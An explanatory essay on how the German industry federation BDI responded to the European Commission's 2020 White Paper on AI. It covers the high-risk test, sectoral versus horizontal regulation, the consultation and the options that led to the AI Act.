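# BDI's response to the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

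## What the Commission proposed in February 2020

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the executive body that drafts EU laws, published a White Paper on artificial intelligence (AI) and asked the public how the EU should regulate the technology. A White Paper sets out policy options before a law is drafted. The Federation of German Industries (BDI, from its German initials) was one of the organisations that responded, and it published its assessment in June 2020.

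BDI is the umbrella organisation of Germany's industrial trade associations, and companies cannot join it directly. It represents 38 sector associations, which join voluntarily (BDI, *Members*), and through them more than 100,000 companies with over eight million employees (BDI, *About us*). Industry generates just under a quarter of German GDP. The associations choose who sits on BDI's committees, and one advantage of membership, according to BDI (2021), is that one sector's concern can become a demand of industry as a whole. AI rules matter to makers of machines, vehicles and electrical equipment because they use AI in their own plants, for instance to predict when a machine will need maintenance, and build it into what they sell. Many of those products must already pass EU safety checks before they reach the market, so a law on AI would add to rules that their engineers know well.

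### Excellence and trust

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) has two parts. The first, on an "ecosystem of excellence", covers investment, research, skills and the uptake of AI. The second, on an "ecosystem of trust", covers regulation.

The main concern in the first half of the White Paper was investment. Europe invested about €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with about €12.1 billion in North America and €6.5 billion in Asia. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the next decade. It proposed testing centres, a public-private partnership in AI, data and robotics, and a €100 million pilot scheme for equity finance. Each member state would also have at least one "digital innovation hub", a centre that helps smaller companies adopt new technology, that was highly specialised in AI.

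The Commission considered Europe relatively weak in consumer platforms but strong in digitised industry and business-to-business (B2B) applications. Europe made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots, and over half of its top manufacturers had at least one use of AI in their operations, compared with 30% in Japan and 28% in the United States. The Commission also expected the data economy to shift towards industry. At the time, 80% of data was processed in data centres and 20% in connected objects, such as cars and manufacturing robots, or in computing facilities close to the user. The Commission expected those proportions to change markedly by 2025.

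Much of the Commission's hope for European AI rested on the kind of company that BDI represents, but the harms it worried about came mostly from other sources. Its examples included software that predicts reoffending differently for nationals and foreigners, facial analysis that often misidentifies the gender of darker-skinned women, and employers who use AI to monitor their staff. Its main example of a dangerous product was an autonomous car that misreads an object on the road.

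The European Commission gave two reasons for new rules. The first was that opaque AI systems make it hard for authorities and injured people to establish whether someone has broken existing law. The second was that national governments had begun to act separately, which the European Commission feared would fragment the single market. Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had a voluntary certification system, and Germany's Data Ethics Commission had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules at all to a complete ban. The White Paper concluded cautiously that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed" alongside changes to existing laws.

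### The test for high-risk applications

The Commission wanted a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a use of AI could cause, but its proposal had only two categories. High-risk applications would face mandatory requirements, and all others would be subject only to existing law.

An application would normally have to meet two criteria to count as high-risk.

1. The sector. The application operates in a sector where, given what typically goes on there, significant risks are likely. The new law would list these sectors exhaustively, and the EU would review the list from time to time. The Commission named healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples.
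2. The use. Within that sector, the application serves a purpose that is itself likely to create significant risks. The Commission suggested looking at the effect on the people or companies concerned: legal or similarly significant effects on their rights, a risk of injury, death or significant damage, or effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

The criteria are cumulative, so an application that fails either one does not count as high-risk. The Commission gave the example of a hospital's appointment system. Healthcare meets the first criterion, but a flaw in appointment scheduling will not normally cause enough harm to justify legislation. The European Commission's factsheet *Excellence and trust in artificial intelligence* (2020) summarised the test as "a critical use in a critical sector". Its list of critical sectors differed slightly from the White Paper's, including police and the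 legal system but omitting energy.

As an exception, some uses would count as high-risk in any sector. The Commission gave as examples recruitment, situations affecting workers' rights, and remote biometric identification (such as picking people out of a crowd by their faces) together with other intrusive surveillance. The list of sectors would be closed, but the Commission said it might add uses affecting consumer rights to these exceptions.

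Three cases show how the test would have worked.

The first example is a camera system that inspects welds in a factory. Manufacturing was not among the sectors that the Commission named, so the camera fails the first criterion and the analysis stops there, even if a missed crack could be serious. This result is uncertain because the named sectors were only examples, and because the criterion does not make clear whether a camera in a plant that makes railway carriages operates in manufacturing or in transport. If the factory also used the images to rate its welders, the system could come under the exception for workers' rights.

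Software that controls an electricity grid, by contrast, is high-risk. It meets the first criterion because energy was on the list, and the second because a fault could black out a region, endangering lives and causing heavy damage, with no way for customers to avoid the effects. Like the hospital's appointment system, a program that books meter readings for the same grid company would presumably not be high-risk.

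The White Paper makes recruitment an exception to the two criteria, so software that screens job applicants is high-risk whatever the employer's sector. An industrial company could therefore have a high-risk program in its personnel department even if nothing on its factory floor was high-risk.

### What would follow from the label "high-risk"

The European Commission proposed six groups of requirements for high-risk applications:

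- Training data: data sets broad enough to cover the situations in which the system could become dangerous, and representative enough to prevent unlawful discrimination, with protection for personal data.
- Records: documentation of the data, of how the developer selected it, and of the methods for building and testing the system. In some justified cases the company would have to keep the data sets themselves.
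- Information: a clear account of what the system can and cannot do, for those who deploy it. Separately, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- Robustness and accuracy: reliable behaviour throughout the system's life, reproducible results, and resistance to attack and manipulation.
- Human oversight: in a form that depends on the use. A person might have to approve each decision beforehand, review it afterwards, or be able to stop the system while it runs.
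- Remote biometric identification: specific requirements of its own, after a Europe-wide debate on whether any circumstances justify its use in public places.

Each duty would fall on whoever was best placed to deal with the risk. That might be the developer at one stage and the company using the system at another. Suppliers from outside the EU would also have to comply.

Before a high-risk application went on the market, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. This could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could extend to the algorithms and the training data. A system that kept learning after it was sold might need repeated assessments, and one that failed because of its data might have to be retrained in the EU. Probably most important for industry, the Commission wanted to make the check part of the assessment procedures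 that already existed for many products, and would create new procedures only where there were none.

For all other applications, the Commission suggested a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the high-risk requirements, or a similar set written for the label, and advertise this with a quality mark. Once it used the label, it would be bound by the requirements. The maker of the weld camera could have applied for the label.

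### The rules that machines already faced

On the same day, the European Commission also published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which examined whether existing law could cope with AI, connected devices and robots. On safety, the Commission found that it mostly could. EU product law is technology-neutral, so it covers a machine whether or not the machine contains AI. But much of that law assumes that a product stays the same after it is sold, while software can change as it learns or receives updates. The Commission also found little or nothing explicit on faulty data, opaque algorithms or human oversight of self-learning products, and generally no specific provisions for software sold separately from a device.

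On liability, the Commission started from the existing rule that a victim who claims against a producer must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. That could be very hard with an opaque system. For AI with a special risk profile, the Commission asked for views on strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault, perhaps with compulsory insurance. An expert group's examples of such AI included driverless vehicles, drones and the management of power distribution. For the large majority of applications, the Commission was considering only whether to ease the burden of proof.

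Both documents raise the question of whether to regulate AI through sector-specific or horizontal legislation, which matters a great deal to manufacturers. Sector-specific legislation covers one field, such as machinery, vehicles or medical devices, while horizontal legislation would be one law for AI in every sector. The EU's machinery directive, 2006/42/EC, is an example of sector-specific legislation. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer must identify a machine's hazards, assess the risk of severe injury, and design the machine to reduce that risk. The manufacturer then documents the result, carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration, and affixes the CE marking that allows sale throughout the EU. The European Commission pointed out that the directive already required that a software fault in the control system must not lead to a hazardous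 situation.

The directive does not specify how engineers should achieve this. Until the mid-1980s, EU product laws contained detailed technical specifications, and lawmakers had to amend them whenever the technology changed, according to the industry association Orgalim's *FAQs Support document for the NLF*. Since then, the laws have set "essential requirements" and left the detail to technical standards. Following the standards is voluntary, but products that meet them are presumed to comply with the requirements. In 2008 the EU consolidated this method in the New Legislative Framework. Its core is a set of model provisions on matters such as conformity assessment. Lawmakers apply these provisions to each sectoral law so that the laws are consistent with one another, as Ashton (2026) explains in *European product act*. The Machinery Directive is older than the framework but divides the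 work between law and standards in the same way. Its successor, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, follows the framework's model, and the old directive applies until 20 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *New legislative framework*.

Sectoral and horizontal laws regulate different aspects of the same product. Suppose a packaging robot uses a trained vision system to find boxes. Machinery law, which is sectoral, covers the risk that the arm will injure somebody, whether or not the robot uses AI. A horizontal AI law covers the training data, the records and the human oversight, and its requirements also apply to software in a benefits office. A sectoral law can set precise rules on crushing hazards and emergency stops, but machinery law doesn't help a job applicant rejected by recruitment software, because that software is not a machine.

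The European Commission proposed to leave matters already covered by sectoral law under that law, let sector authorities keep their powers, and add a new framework to fill the gaps. A 2019 test had helped show where those gaps were. More than 350 companies and other organisations tried out a checklist from the Commission's expert group on AI ethics. Existing law already included a number of the group's principles, but in many sectors it did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The draft law would have to settle how a machine maker would fit such additions into an existing conformity assessment.

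### The consultation

The Commission opened a public consultation on the day it published the White Paper. Anyone inside or outside the EU could take part. The Commission extended the original deadline of 19 May 2020 to 31 May and then, according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020), to 14 June.

The main instrument was an online questionnaire in three sections, one each for excellence, trust, and safety and liability. The copy that the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU filled in on the last day, AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), shows how little room there was for argument. Respondents rated proposals from 1 to 5, ticked boxes, and could generally add comments of up to 500 characters. On regulation, the form asked whether current legislation was fully sufficient, might have some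 gaps, or needed a new law beside it. It went on to ask whether new compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications, and whether the respondent agreed with the Commission's way of identifying them. (For this last point the form referred people to section 5.B of the White Paper. The test is in 5.C.)

Five hundred characters is hardly enough to explain how a new law would interact with the rules for lifts, cars or machine tools, so the form let organisations upload a full position paper at the end. BDI published its own on 18 June 2020, four days after the consultation closed.

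## What BDI told the Commission in June 2020

BDI's *White Paper on AI of the European Commission* (2020) is a three-sentence notice in which BDI reports making a "comprehensive assessment" of the Commission's proposal. The full assessment does not appear to be available online, so the best evidence of BDI's reasoning is what it published in the surrounding years on data, digital platforms and the later draft law. Those papers are fairly consistent, but they cannot establish what BDI wrote about AI in June 2020 or how strongly it argued.

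It is also unclear from the notice whether BDI took part in the consultation. The notice does not mention a submission and is dated after the deadline, but BDI may have submitted its paper in time and published it a few days later. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European association of digital technology companies, published its own consultation response on 17 June, which was also after the deadline.

### Risk and the high-risk test

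BDI's earliest clear statement on risk is in *EU rules for artificial intelligence* (2021), its response to the draft law of April that year. BDI welcomed the Commission's risk-based approach in principle but found the draft's definition of high-risk applications too broad for less risky industrial uses.

An industrial association has reason to want duties to depend on risk, because many factory uses of AI mainly endanger the factory's own profits. If a camera system wrongly rejects 2% of good parts, the manufacturer pays for the scrap and has a strong reason to fix the camera. A law that required the same paperwork for this camera as for software that controls a power grid would add cost and protect almost no one.

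BDI's examples in 2021 were software that detects production errors, software that sorts customers' e-mails, and chatbots that answer standard enquiries. None of these would normally have been high-risk under the White Paper's two criteria. Manufacturing was not among the named sectors, and although a hospital or an energy company might sort its e-mails with AI, a misfiled e-mail will seldom cause significant harm. BDI's 2021 complaint was therefore about a different test, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to BDI in June 2020.

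The White Paper's test posed a problem for industrial suppliers whose products were used both inside and outside the listed sectors. Suppose a company sells software that predicts when bearings will fail. A wrong prediction about a conveyor belt in a bottling plant would stop production for an afternoon, but on a train it could cause a derailment, and transport was one of the Commission's sectors. The supplier would have to meet the mandatory requirements for the railway but not for the bottling plant. It would probably build the whole product to the stricter standard or stop selling to railways.

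BDI presented its examples as applications of "low complexity", but complexity is a poor guide to risk. A simple scoring formula can shut people out of jobs, while a large neural network that sorts screws may pose little danger. Even the risk of error detection depends on the errors it looks for, since a missed scratch on a bottle matters little but a missed crack in a brake disc could kill someone.

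Much of BDI's case on AI depends on the argument that existing legal duties apply whether or not a company uses AI. For example, a carmaker must already ensure that its brakes are safe, whether a person or a camera inspects them.

### Existing law or a new one

Both before and after June 2020, BDI presumed that existing law was good enough and that anyone who wanted more rules had to justify them. In 2018 it considered the legal framework well prepared for digitalisation, with at most a few areas that might need adjustment after careful examination. In September 2020 it responded to plans for new rules on online platforms in its *EU Commission consultation on the Digital Services Act*. It argued that new regulatory measures would strongly encroach on entrepreneurial freedom and that the legislator had to justify them.

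BDI did want governments to act on the other half of the Commission's programme. *Strengthening Europe's digital sovereignty sustainably* (2020), published on 25 June, a week after the AI notice, called for investment in clearly defined future technologies together with private companies, better digital skills, and regulatory conditions that promote innovation. BDI defined digital sovereignty as the ability of citizens, companies and states to make their own decisions in digital matters. It supported that aim but warned that it could turn into protectionism. These proposals were close to the White Paper's "ecosystem of excellence", so BDI's disagreements with the Commission were probably about regulation.

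The September paper also shows that BDI did not oppose horizontal legislation in itself. BDI doubted the need for new platform rules partly because EU competition law, which is horizontal, already gave "general, sector-independent protection". It objected to adding rules on matters that existing law already covered. Sectoral product law already covered machines, vehicles and medical devices, so the same principle would lead to sector-specific rules for AI. Bitkom (2020), the German digital industry's association, drew that conclusion at the time and opposed a dedicated AI directive. BDI did so explicitly only much later, in its *Digital fitness check* (2026), where it asked the EU to move the high-risk duties for many products into sectoral laws.

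There is a good practical case for this preference. A separate AI law could require a second risk assessment and a second technical file for the same packaging robot, perhaps reviewed by a different authority. The two sets of rules might also conflict. A duty of human oversight could require that an operator be able to override the software, while a safety rule requires that nobody be able to override the mechanism that stops the arm when a guard is open. A machinery law is a sensible place to settle which requirement engineers should follow.

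The Commission had partly addressed this by proposing to build its checks into existing assessment procedures. The remaining question was whether existing law covered the harms AI could cause.

Existing law covered much of physical safety. The European Commission's companion report on safety and liability discussed fruit-picking robots, whose software could already classify fruit correctly more than 90% of the time. Gaps in the training data might still lead such a robot to injure a person or an animal. However, the Commission considered that producers should already anticipate, when they design and test a product, whether its data are accurate enough for its safety functions. For instance, the designers of an object detector should test it in poor light as well as in normal light. This supports BDI's view, because a general duty to make a machine safe can cover bad training data without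 mentioning it.

But the White Paper also identified gaps that such a general duty would not close. General safety law applied to products and not to services, so it did not in principle cover health, financial or transport services based on AI. Responsibility could also become unclear when someone other than the producer added AI to a product already on the market. This is common in industry, for example when a factory buys a vision system from a software company and fits it to a ten-year-old press.

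Discrimination is a harder problem for BDI's argument because machinery law was never meant to prevent it. But EU directives already require equal treatment at work regardless of sex or ethnic origin, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what companies may do with personal data. These laws apply whether a manager or a program makes the decision. BDI's strongest reply would therefore be that discrimination is already illegal and that authorities should enforce the existing rules.

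The Commission's answer was that AI systems can be opaque, so an applicant who cannot find out how a program ranked her will struggle to show that it gave her a lower score because she is a woman. The Commission added that a biased system could affect many more people than one biased manager, without the social controls that restrain human behaviour. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (2020) likewise wanted an AI law to complement the GDPR on profiling and scoring.

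A machine has to pass its conformity assessment before anyone buys it, while discrimination law depends heavily on complaints from people who have already been harmed and may not know it. Wendehorst's *Liability for artificial intelligence* (2022), a legal scholar's chapter, separates safety risks from fundamental rights risks on similar grounds and finds that liability for fundamental rights risks is largely unexplored.

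The argument from existing law is therefore convincing for the packaging robot but weak for recruitment software. It is a good reason to put AI requirements for machines into machinery law, but it does not justify omitting a horizontal law for uses that no product law covers.

### Business customers and consumers

BDI first argued for treating industry differently in its work on data and platforms, some years before the White Paper. In a German position paper on the data economy, BDI (2017) argued that the EU did not, for the time being, need rules on who owns industrial data or who may access them. It explained that machine data usually contain information about machines, the environment or industrial processes, not people. BDI saw great potential for new business models using these data, particularly between companies.

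BDI next published *German digital industry platforms* (2018), whose subtitle included the demand "Avoid unnecessary regulation!" BDI defined a digital platform as an intermediary that connects two or more market participants. Besides sales platforms, industrial platforms include those for managing supply chains, sharing knowledge, and connecting machines to one another. BDI cited a survey in which 77% of companies expected industrial internet platforms to become important or very important for their sector within ten years. It saw no need to regulate these platforms and considered contracts adequate for settling who may use machine data.

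BDI separated B2B from business-to-consumer (B2C) platforms mainly because, it argued, the asymmetry of information between a platform's provider and its users is greater in B2C. A consumer who joins a shopping platform accepts terms that she has probably not read and could not change, whereas a machine builder that connects its presses to an industrial platform can have its engineers examine the service and its lawyers negotiate the contract. The contract then provides much of the protection that the shopper gets from consumer law.

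By September 2020, BDI was demanding that the EU explicitly exempt B2B and industrial platforms from any ex-ante regulation, meaning rules that bind companies in advance instead of punishing abuses afterwards. It warned that the recent successes of European industrial platforms would otherwise be at risk. It also insisted that freedom of contract applies to all companies.

It is not known whether BDI applied this reasoning to AI in its June assessment. The Wirtschaftsrat, another German business association, asked for B2B and B2C uses of AI to be kept apart in *Rahmenbedingungen für Künstliche Intelligenz in der EU*, its paper on the White Paper. BDI made the argument most plainly in 2026, during talks on amending the AI Act, when its deputy director general, Holger Lösch, complained that industrial AI was too often regulated like "generic consumer applications".

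The argument about platforms is hard to apply to AI because it concerns the two parties to a contract, while AI often affects somebody else. When an employer buys recruitment software from a supplier, both are companies that can take legal advice, and their contract may be fair. But the job applicant has no say in its terms and probably cannot see how the software works. The data are also about her, not about a machine. None of the reasons BDI gave for leaving B2B platforms alone applies in her case.

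The identity of the buyer turns out to be a poor guide to risk in general:

| Application | Buyer | Who mainly bears the harm | Under the White Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection | Manufacturer | The manufacturer, or users of the product | Probably not high-risk |
| Grid control | Grid operator | Households and companies | High-risk |
| Recruitment software | Employer | Job applicants | High-risk |
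| Sorting of holiday photos | Consumer | The consumer, slightly | Not high-risk |

Both high-risk applications in the table are B2B, and the only consumer application is the least harmful of the four. An exemption for all B2B uses would have removed some of the Commission's clearest examples from the high-risk category. The Commission's test also counted effects on companies as well as individuals.

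The assumption that companies are well informed does not always hold either. A large carmaker can demand test results from its suppliers and send its own specialists to check them, but a metal workshop with thirty employees will mostly have to rely on the seller's marketing material. If even the developer cannot explain how a model works, neither company can obtain an explanation through negotiation.

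An exemption for industrial AI that works on machine data would draw a better line than the one between B2B and B2C, and BDI's texts support it. In its platform papers, BDI generally had industrial uses in mind, and in 2017 it stressed that industrial data are usually about machines. The exemption would cover the weld camera and exclude recruitment software, which is B2B but hardly industrial.

Even this line needs two qualifications. First, BDI itself wrote "usually", and a welding station's log, for example, also records when the welder took a break. Second, a power grid's control system may process only machine data and still be dangerous. BDI could answer that data protection and labour law deal with the welder, and that energy law deals with the grid. The exemption would then cover AI that works on machine data, affects outsiders only through physical safety, and already comes under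 a law that protects that safety. It would depend on whom the AI can harm, and hardly at all on who buys it. BDI did not set out its position in this form, but this is probably the most defensible version that is consistent with its papers.

### Definition, data, checks and liability

On the more technical parts of the White Paper, BDI's known statements are either older than the consultation or a good deal later.

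The Commission wanted a definition of AI flexible enough to allow for technical progress and precise enough to give legal certainty. Machine makers had a particular interest in precision because their products are full of ordinary control software, such as a program that slows a motor when it gets too hot. Under a loose definition, this software could count as AI and bring a conventional machine within the new law. BDI's calls for a narrower definition date from 2023. It made them first in joint demands for the AI Act with BDA, the confederation of German employers (BDI and BDA, 2023), and then in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023).

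In 2018, BDI argued that non-personal data needed no regulation, trusting contracts to settle who may obtain and use it. The White Paper's requirements concerned data quality, which that argument does not address. Quality rules pose a different problem for industry. A training set for a weld camera should include dangerous defects, but a well-run factory produces very few of them. A developer may therefore have thousands of pictures of sound welds and only a handful of dangerous cracks.

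Confidentiality was probably another concern, because production data can reveal how a factory works and how much it wastes. The Commission proposed that companies make their records, and where relevant their data sets, available to authorities on request, with arrangements to protect trade secrets where necessary.

The closest evidence of BDI's view on conformity assessment is a February 2021 position paper on cybersecurity requirements for products, published with the German standards organisations DIN and DKE. The three organisations asked for coherent legal provisions and warned against hasty additions to the existing requirements. The same concern would apply to the White Paper's idea of repeated assessments for systems that keep learning after they are sold. A manufacturer that updates its software every month could not plan its releases without knowing which changes require a new assessment.

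The Commission had committed itself least on liability. BDI's platform paper of September 2020 discusses liability for illegal content that users upload, not for harm such as a robot injuring a worker. BDI set out its position on damage caused by AI in *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie* in December 2024. It saw no gap in the law and no need for a separate directive on AI liability. It wanted the EU to apply its recent laws first and add specific measures only if an evaluation showed they were necessary. BDI had taken much the same view of industrial data seven years earlier, when it asked for no new rules "for the time being".

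## How others answered and why the Commission chose one law for all sectors

More than 1,250 stakeholders commented on the White Paper, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the study of policy options that accompanied the draft law. Few considered existing law sufficient. Among small and medium-sized companies, 16% considered it sufficient, 37% saw gaps in it and 40% wanted new legislation. Among academic and research institutions, 2% considered it sufficient and 48% wanted new legislation. Most large companies also considered existing law insufficient.

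BDI's usual starting point, that existing law is enough, was therefore a minority view. Large companies made up 25% of those who held it and business associations 22%, about twice their share of all respondents. Another 25% were individual EU citizens.

Respondents were more evenly split on whether compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk applications. Wahl (2020), in *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation of AI White Paper*, reported that 42.5% of all respondents agreed and 30.6% were doubtful. Respondents disagreed far less about what the requirements should contain. Between 83% and 91% rated each of the main items, from training data and record-keeping to human oversight and clear liability rules, as important or very important. These percentages cover only people and organisations that chose to answer, so they are a poor guide to the views of European companies or citizens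 in general.

### The industry associations

BDI's peers all wanted the Commission to start from existing law, but they differed on how much of its plan they could accept.

Bitkom opposed a dedicated AI directive and saw no major gaps in EU law. In practice, it argued, companies would have to determine whether each data-driven product was AI and, if so, whether the application was high-risk. It considered neither of the White Paper's definitions of AI suitable for the first question. Bitkom also doubted that a lack of trust was the main obstacle to AI in Europe, and suspected expected costs and legal uncertainty instead. A new law would add costs but might reduce uncertainty, so this diagnosis does not settle the case against one.

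The Wirtschaftsrat went further and rejected the planned framework altogether, arguing that it would single out one technology. It claimed that 80 to 90% of industrial AI applications needed no new regulation. It cited no source for this figure and argued only that laws such as the GDPR and the Machinery Directive already covered these applications.

Even if the figure is right, it is a weak objection to a law limited to high-risk uses. The European Commission later estimated that such a law would affect no more than 5 to 15% of all AI applications, leaving at least 85% free of the mandatory requirements. The Commission had not measured this either; the list of high-risk uses was still open, and it reasoned that they would be exceptional. One figure covers industrial applications and the other covers all applications, but the two sides evidently had similar views on how much AI should be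 exempt.

The Wirtschaftsrat also pointed out that when German lawmakers wrote the first road traffic act in the early twentieth century, they did not try to anticipate automated driving, and regulated it only once the technology existed. This is a sensible argument against regulating machines that do not yet exist, but it is weaker against rules for recruitment and credit scoring, where companies were already using AI in 2020.

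DIGITALEUROPE (2020) was the most accommodating of the three. It largely agreed with the risk-based approach and called the two cumulative criteria broadly workable, though it wanted the specific use to count more than the sector. It also noted that the test was partly circular, since an application was high-risk if, among other things, its use made significant risks likely. It therefore considered the risk assessment itself the central issue.

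DIGITALEUROPE's request to distinguish B2B from B2C was more modest than the exemption that BDI sought for industrial platforms. It wanted the duties on high-risk systems to fit the context. For example, if a system works badly for some ethnic groups because its training data were not diverse enough, the law might set accuracy thresholds for each group. A system that predicts collisions on a production line needs a different approach because the concern is physical safety. Both examples are convincing, but they differ in the kind of harm and would work just as well if both customers were companies.

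BDI's later statements, at least, put it closer to DIGITALEUROPE than to the Wirtschaftsrat.

### The German government and the critics

The German federal government supported a risk-based framework but wanted more than two levels of risk. The Commission had pointed out gaps in existing law, so the government doubted that existing law alone would be enough for every application not classed as high-risk. It thought applications that could do no harm should face no specific controls.

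The German government also found a weakness in the two-criteria test. The test would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors, which is why the Commission had added exceptions for uses such as recruitment. The government argued that if the test needed exceptions, the Commission should reconsider it. The government suggested a register of high-risk systems and a duty to report accidents and other incidents. It also wanted a definition of AI that covered as many applications as possible, whereas at least 11% of the large companies in the consultation already found the White Paper's definition too broad.

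On two other points the German government was closer to manufacturers. It wanted to keep the existing procedure for products that already had to pass a conformity assessment, and adjust only the substantive requirements. It also thought that training data should only have to cover recognisable and realistic dangers, because people cannot plan for any others. This would help the maker of a weld camera, who could hardly collect examples of every possible crack.

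Civil rights groups thought the White Paper was too weak and wanted the EU to ban some uses of AI. The European Business Review reported that Access Now, a digital rights organisation, used its response to call for bans on indiscriminate biometric surveillance, software that reads emotions from faces, and certain uses of AI at borders. More than 60 organisations later asked the Commission for prohibitions in an open letter. Civil rights groups' demands also covered predictive policing, the allocation of social security benefits, and the assessment of individuals' risk in criminal law.

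Better data and human oversight do not fully meet this objection. They can make facial recognition more accurate, but that makes the problem worse if the objection is that police should not be able to identify everyone in a public square. The Commission accepted the argument for banning general-purpose social scoring by public authorities and certain uses of remote biometric identification. It declined to ban predictive policing or the use of AI in allocating benefits because it thought these systems could be useful with proper safeguards and might reduce discrimination by biased officials.

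Few of these demands concerned factories. They did not fit naturally into machinery law or any other product law, so if the Commission wanted to meet even some of them, it had to legislate elsewhere.

### The options in the impact assessment

The European Commission published the consultation results on 17 July 2020 and announced a detailed impact assessment. A first outline followed on 23 July and set out four options, ranging from the status quo to binding criteria for all applications, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020).

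In its full assessment of April 2021, the Commission compared five options with doing nothing. It judged how well each would protect safety and fundamental rights, provide legal certainty, improve enforcement and keep the single market from fragmenting. It also considered each option's cost, proportionality and consistency with other EU policies.

| Option | What it would do | The Commission's verdict |
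|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label | Bind only companies that choose to join | No guarantee that high-risk systems would join |
| 2. Sector by sector | Amend existing laws and add new ones case by case | Good where it applied, but incomplete |
| 3. One law for high-risk AI | Set common requirements across all sectors | Effective at moderate cost |
| 3+. Option 3 with codes of conduct | Add voluntary codes for all other AI | Preferred |
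| 4. One law for all AI | Impose the same requirements whatever the risk | Disproportionate |

Option 4 would have protected people most comprehensively, but the Commission rejected it because it would have imposed costs on many harmless systems with little benefit. The Commission gave industrial applications as an example of AI that does not depend much on users' trust. This was quite close to what industry had been saying. It also weakens one of the Commission's own reasons for regulation, that rules would create trust and trust would increase the use of AI, so new rules for industrial AI have to be justified mainly on safety grounds.

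For option 3, the Commission estimated that a supplier already following standard business practice would pay at most about €10,000 per high-risk application. Since such suppliers would do some of the work anyway, it expected the additional cost to be about €6,000 to €7,000 by 2025. It compared this with an assumed average development cost of €170,000, and noted that compliance would be a smaller share of the cost for AI built into expensive hardware. If every AI application in the EU had to comply, the total could reach about €3 billion in 2025. If only 5 to 15% of applications were high-risk, as estimated, the total would be €150 million to €450 million. This range depends heavily on the estimated share of high-risk applications, and a few months later BDI complained that the high-risk category was too broad.

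### Why the sector-by-sector option lost

Option 2 was closest to what Bitkom and the Wirtschaftsrat wanted. The EU would have revised existing product laws to cover AI that served as a safety component of a product. The Commission listed 19 such laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars and railways. The EU would also have needed a new law, or an amendment to an existing one, for each use of AI that mainly threatened fundamental rights. The Commission did not want to put these rules into data protection law, which applies to personal data regardless of the technology.

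Where option 2 applied, the Commission thought it would probably limit risks better than a horizontal law, because lawmakers could tailor the duties to each use. It expected the option to work well in healthcare, which already had a well-developed regulatory system. It also assumed that the option would be cost-effective, although it considered the costs impossible to estimate.

The Commission's main objection to relying on sectoral laws was that they would protect people only from the uses of AI that lawmakers had addressed. These laws also tend to focus more on safety than on fundamental rights, and many cover products but not services or stand-alone software. The Commission's example was software that automatically manages critical utilities, much like the grid control system discussed earlier. National governments might fill the gaps in EU law with their own laws, and a company selling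 across Europe would then face several sets of rules.

Timing was also a problem, because the EU would usually act only after a particular use had raised concern, and revising so many laws could take a very long time.

The Commission also expected separate laws for each sector to be inconsistent. Each law might define AI differently, and a system covered by two of them might have to meet two sets of duties. A company with several kinds of AI would not be able to reuse its work from one certification in the next, and the authorities for different sectors would have no common forum.

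This last group of objections is weaker because the Commission defined option 2 as an approach with no coordination between sectors and then criticised it for being uncoordinated. Lawmakers could have written one definition of AI and one set of template requirements and inserted them into each product law. The New Legislative Framework already handled conformity assessment in roughly this way.

The objection about coverage is much stronger, because product laws would not protect a job applicant however well they were coordinated. But it does not follow that the law covering recruitment software should also cover machines. None of the five options simply combined product law for products with a horizontal law for everything else.

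### Whether this answered the objection about duplicate rules

To avoid duplication, the preferred option would require machine manufacturers to go through only one conformity assessment, under existing product law, which would also check the new AI requirements. Other duties in the cross-sector AI law would apply only where product law did not already contain them. The Commission was revising the Machinery Directive at the same time. It planned for the AI law to cover the AI system itself and for machinery law to cover the system's safe integration into the machine, and concluded that the two laws would complement each other and not overlap.

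This answers the fear of double procedures fairly well. The maker of a packaging robot would not need two separate assessments, but it would still have to satisfy two laws. For instance, it would have to show under the AI law that the vision system's training data were good enough, and under machinery law that the robot as a whole was safe with that vision system in it. A bad data set could be a failure under both. If the two laws conflicted, the engineer could not work out from a shared procedure which one to follow.

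The Commission proposed that the AI requirements should not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, whose laws follow an older model than the New Legislative Framework. Lawmakers would instead take the requirements into account when they next amended the rules for those sectors. Carmakers thus got something close to the sectoral solution that much of industry wanted, while machine makers did not. The Commission based this difference on the structure of the existing laws, not on a claim that AI was more dangerous in machines than in cars.

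Oddly, existing EU law could have opposite effects on whether an AI system counted as high-risk. For stand-alone software, the Commission proposed ten criteria, including the severity of the harm, whether people could avoid the system, and how far existing EU law already prevented or reduced the risk. The last of these matched the argument industry favoured, and it could keep an application off the high-risk list. But a safety component in a product would be high-risk if existing safety law required an outside body to assess the product.

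The requirement for an outside assessment is a reasonable and convenient sign of risk, because the EU generally imposes it on more dangerous products. Using this test also left out many industrial uses. A camera that inspects welds, for example, is not normally a safety component of a machine, so it would stay outside the high-risk category. But a manufacturer whose product was already under the closest supervision could fairly ask why it needed more rules.

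On 21 April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, along the lines of option 3+. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series EU Legislation in Progress, describes it as the first attempt to enact a horizontal regulation of AI. The proposal would prohibit a few practices and impose requirements on high-risk systems, but few or none on other systems.

### Who influenced the proposal

Several features of the Commission's preferred option match what respondents had requested. The German government had asked for more than two levels of risk, a register and incident reports. The Commission proposed separate rules for prohibited, high-risk and lightly regulated uses, a public database of certain high-risk systems, and a duty to report serious incidents. It also used existing conformity assessments, as industry had asked.

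A match between what industry requested and what the Commission did does not prove that industry influenced the Commission. The White Paper already contained the idea of using existing assessments, so industry may have been asking for something the Commission had decided to do anyway.

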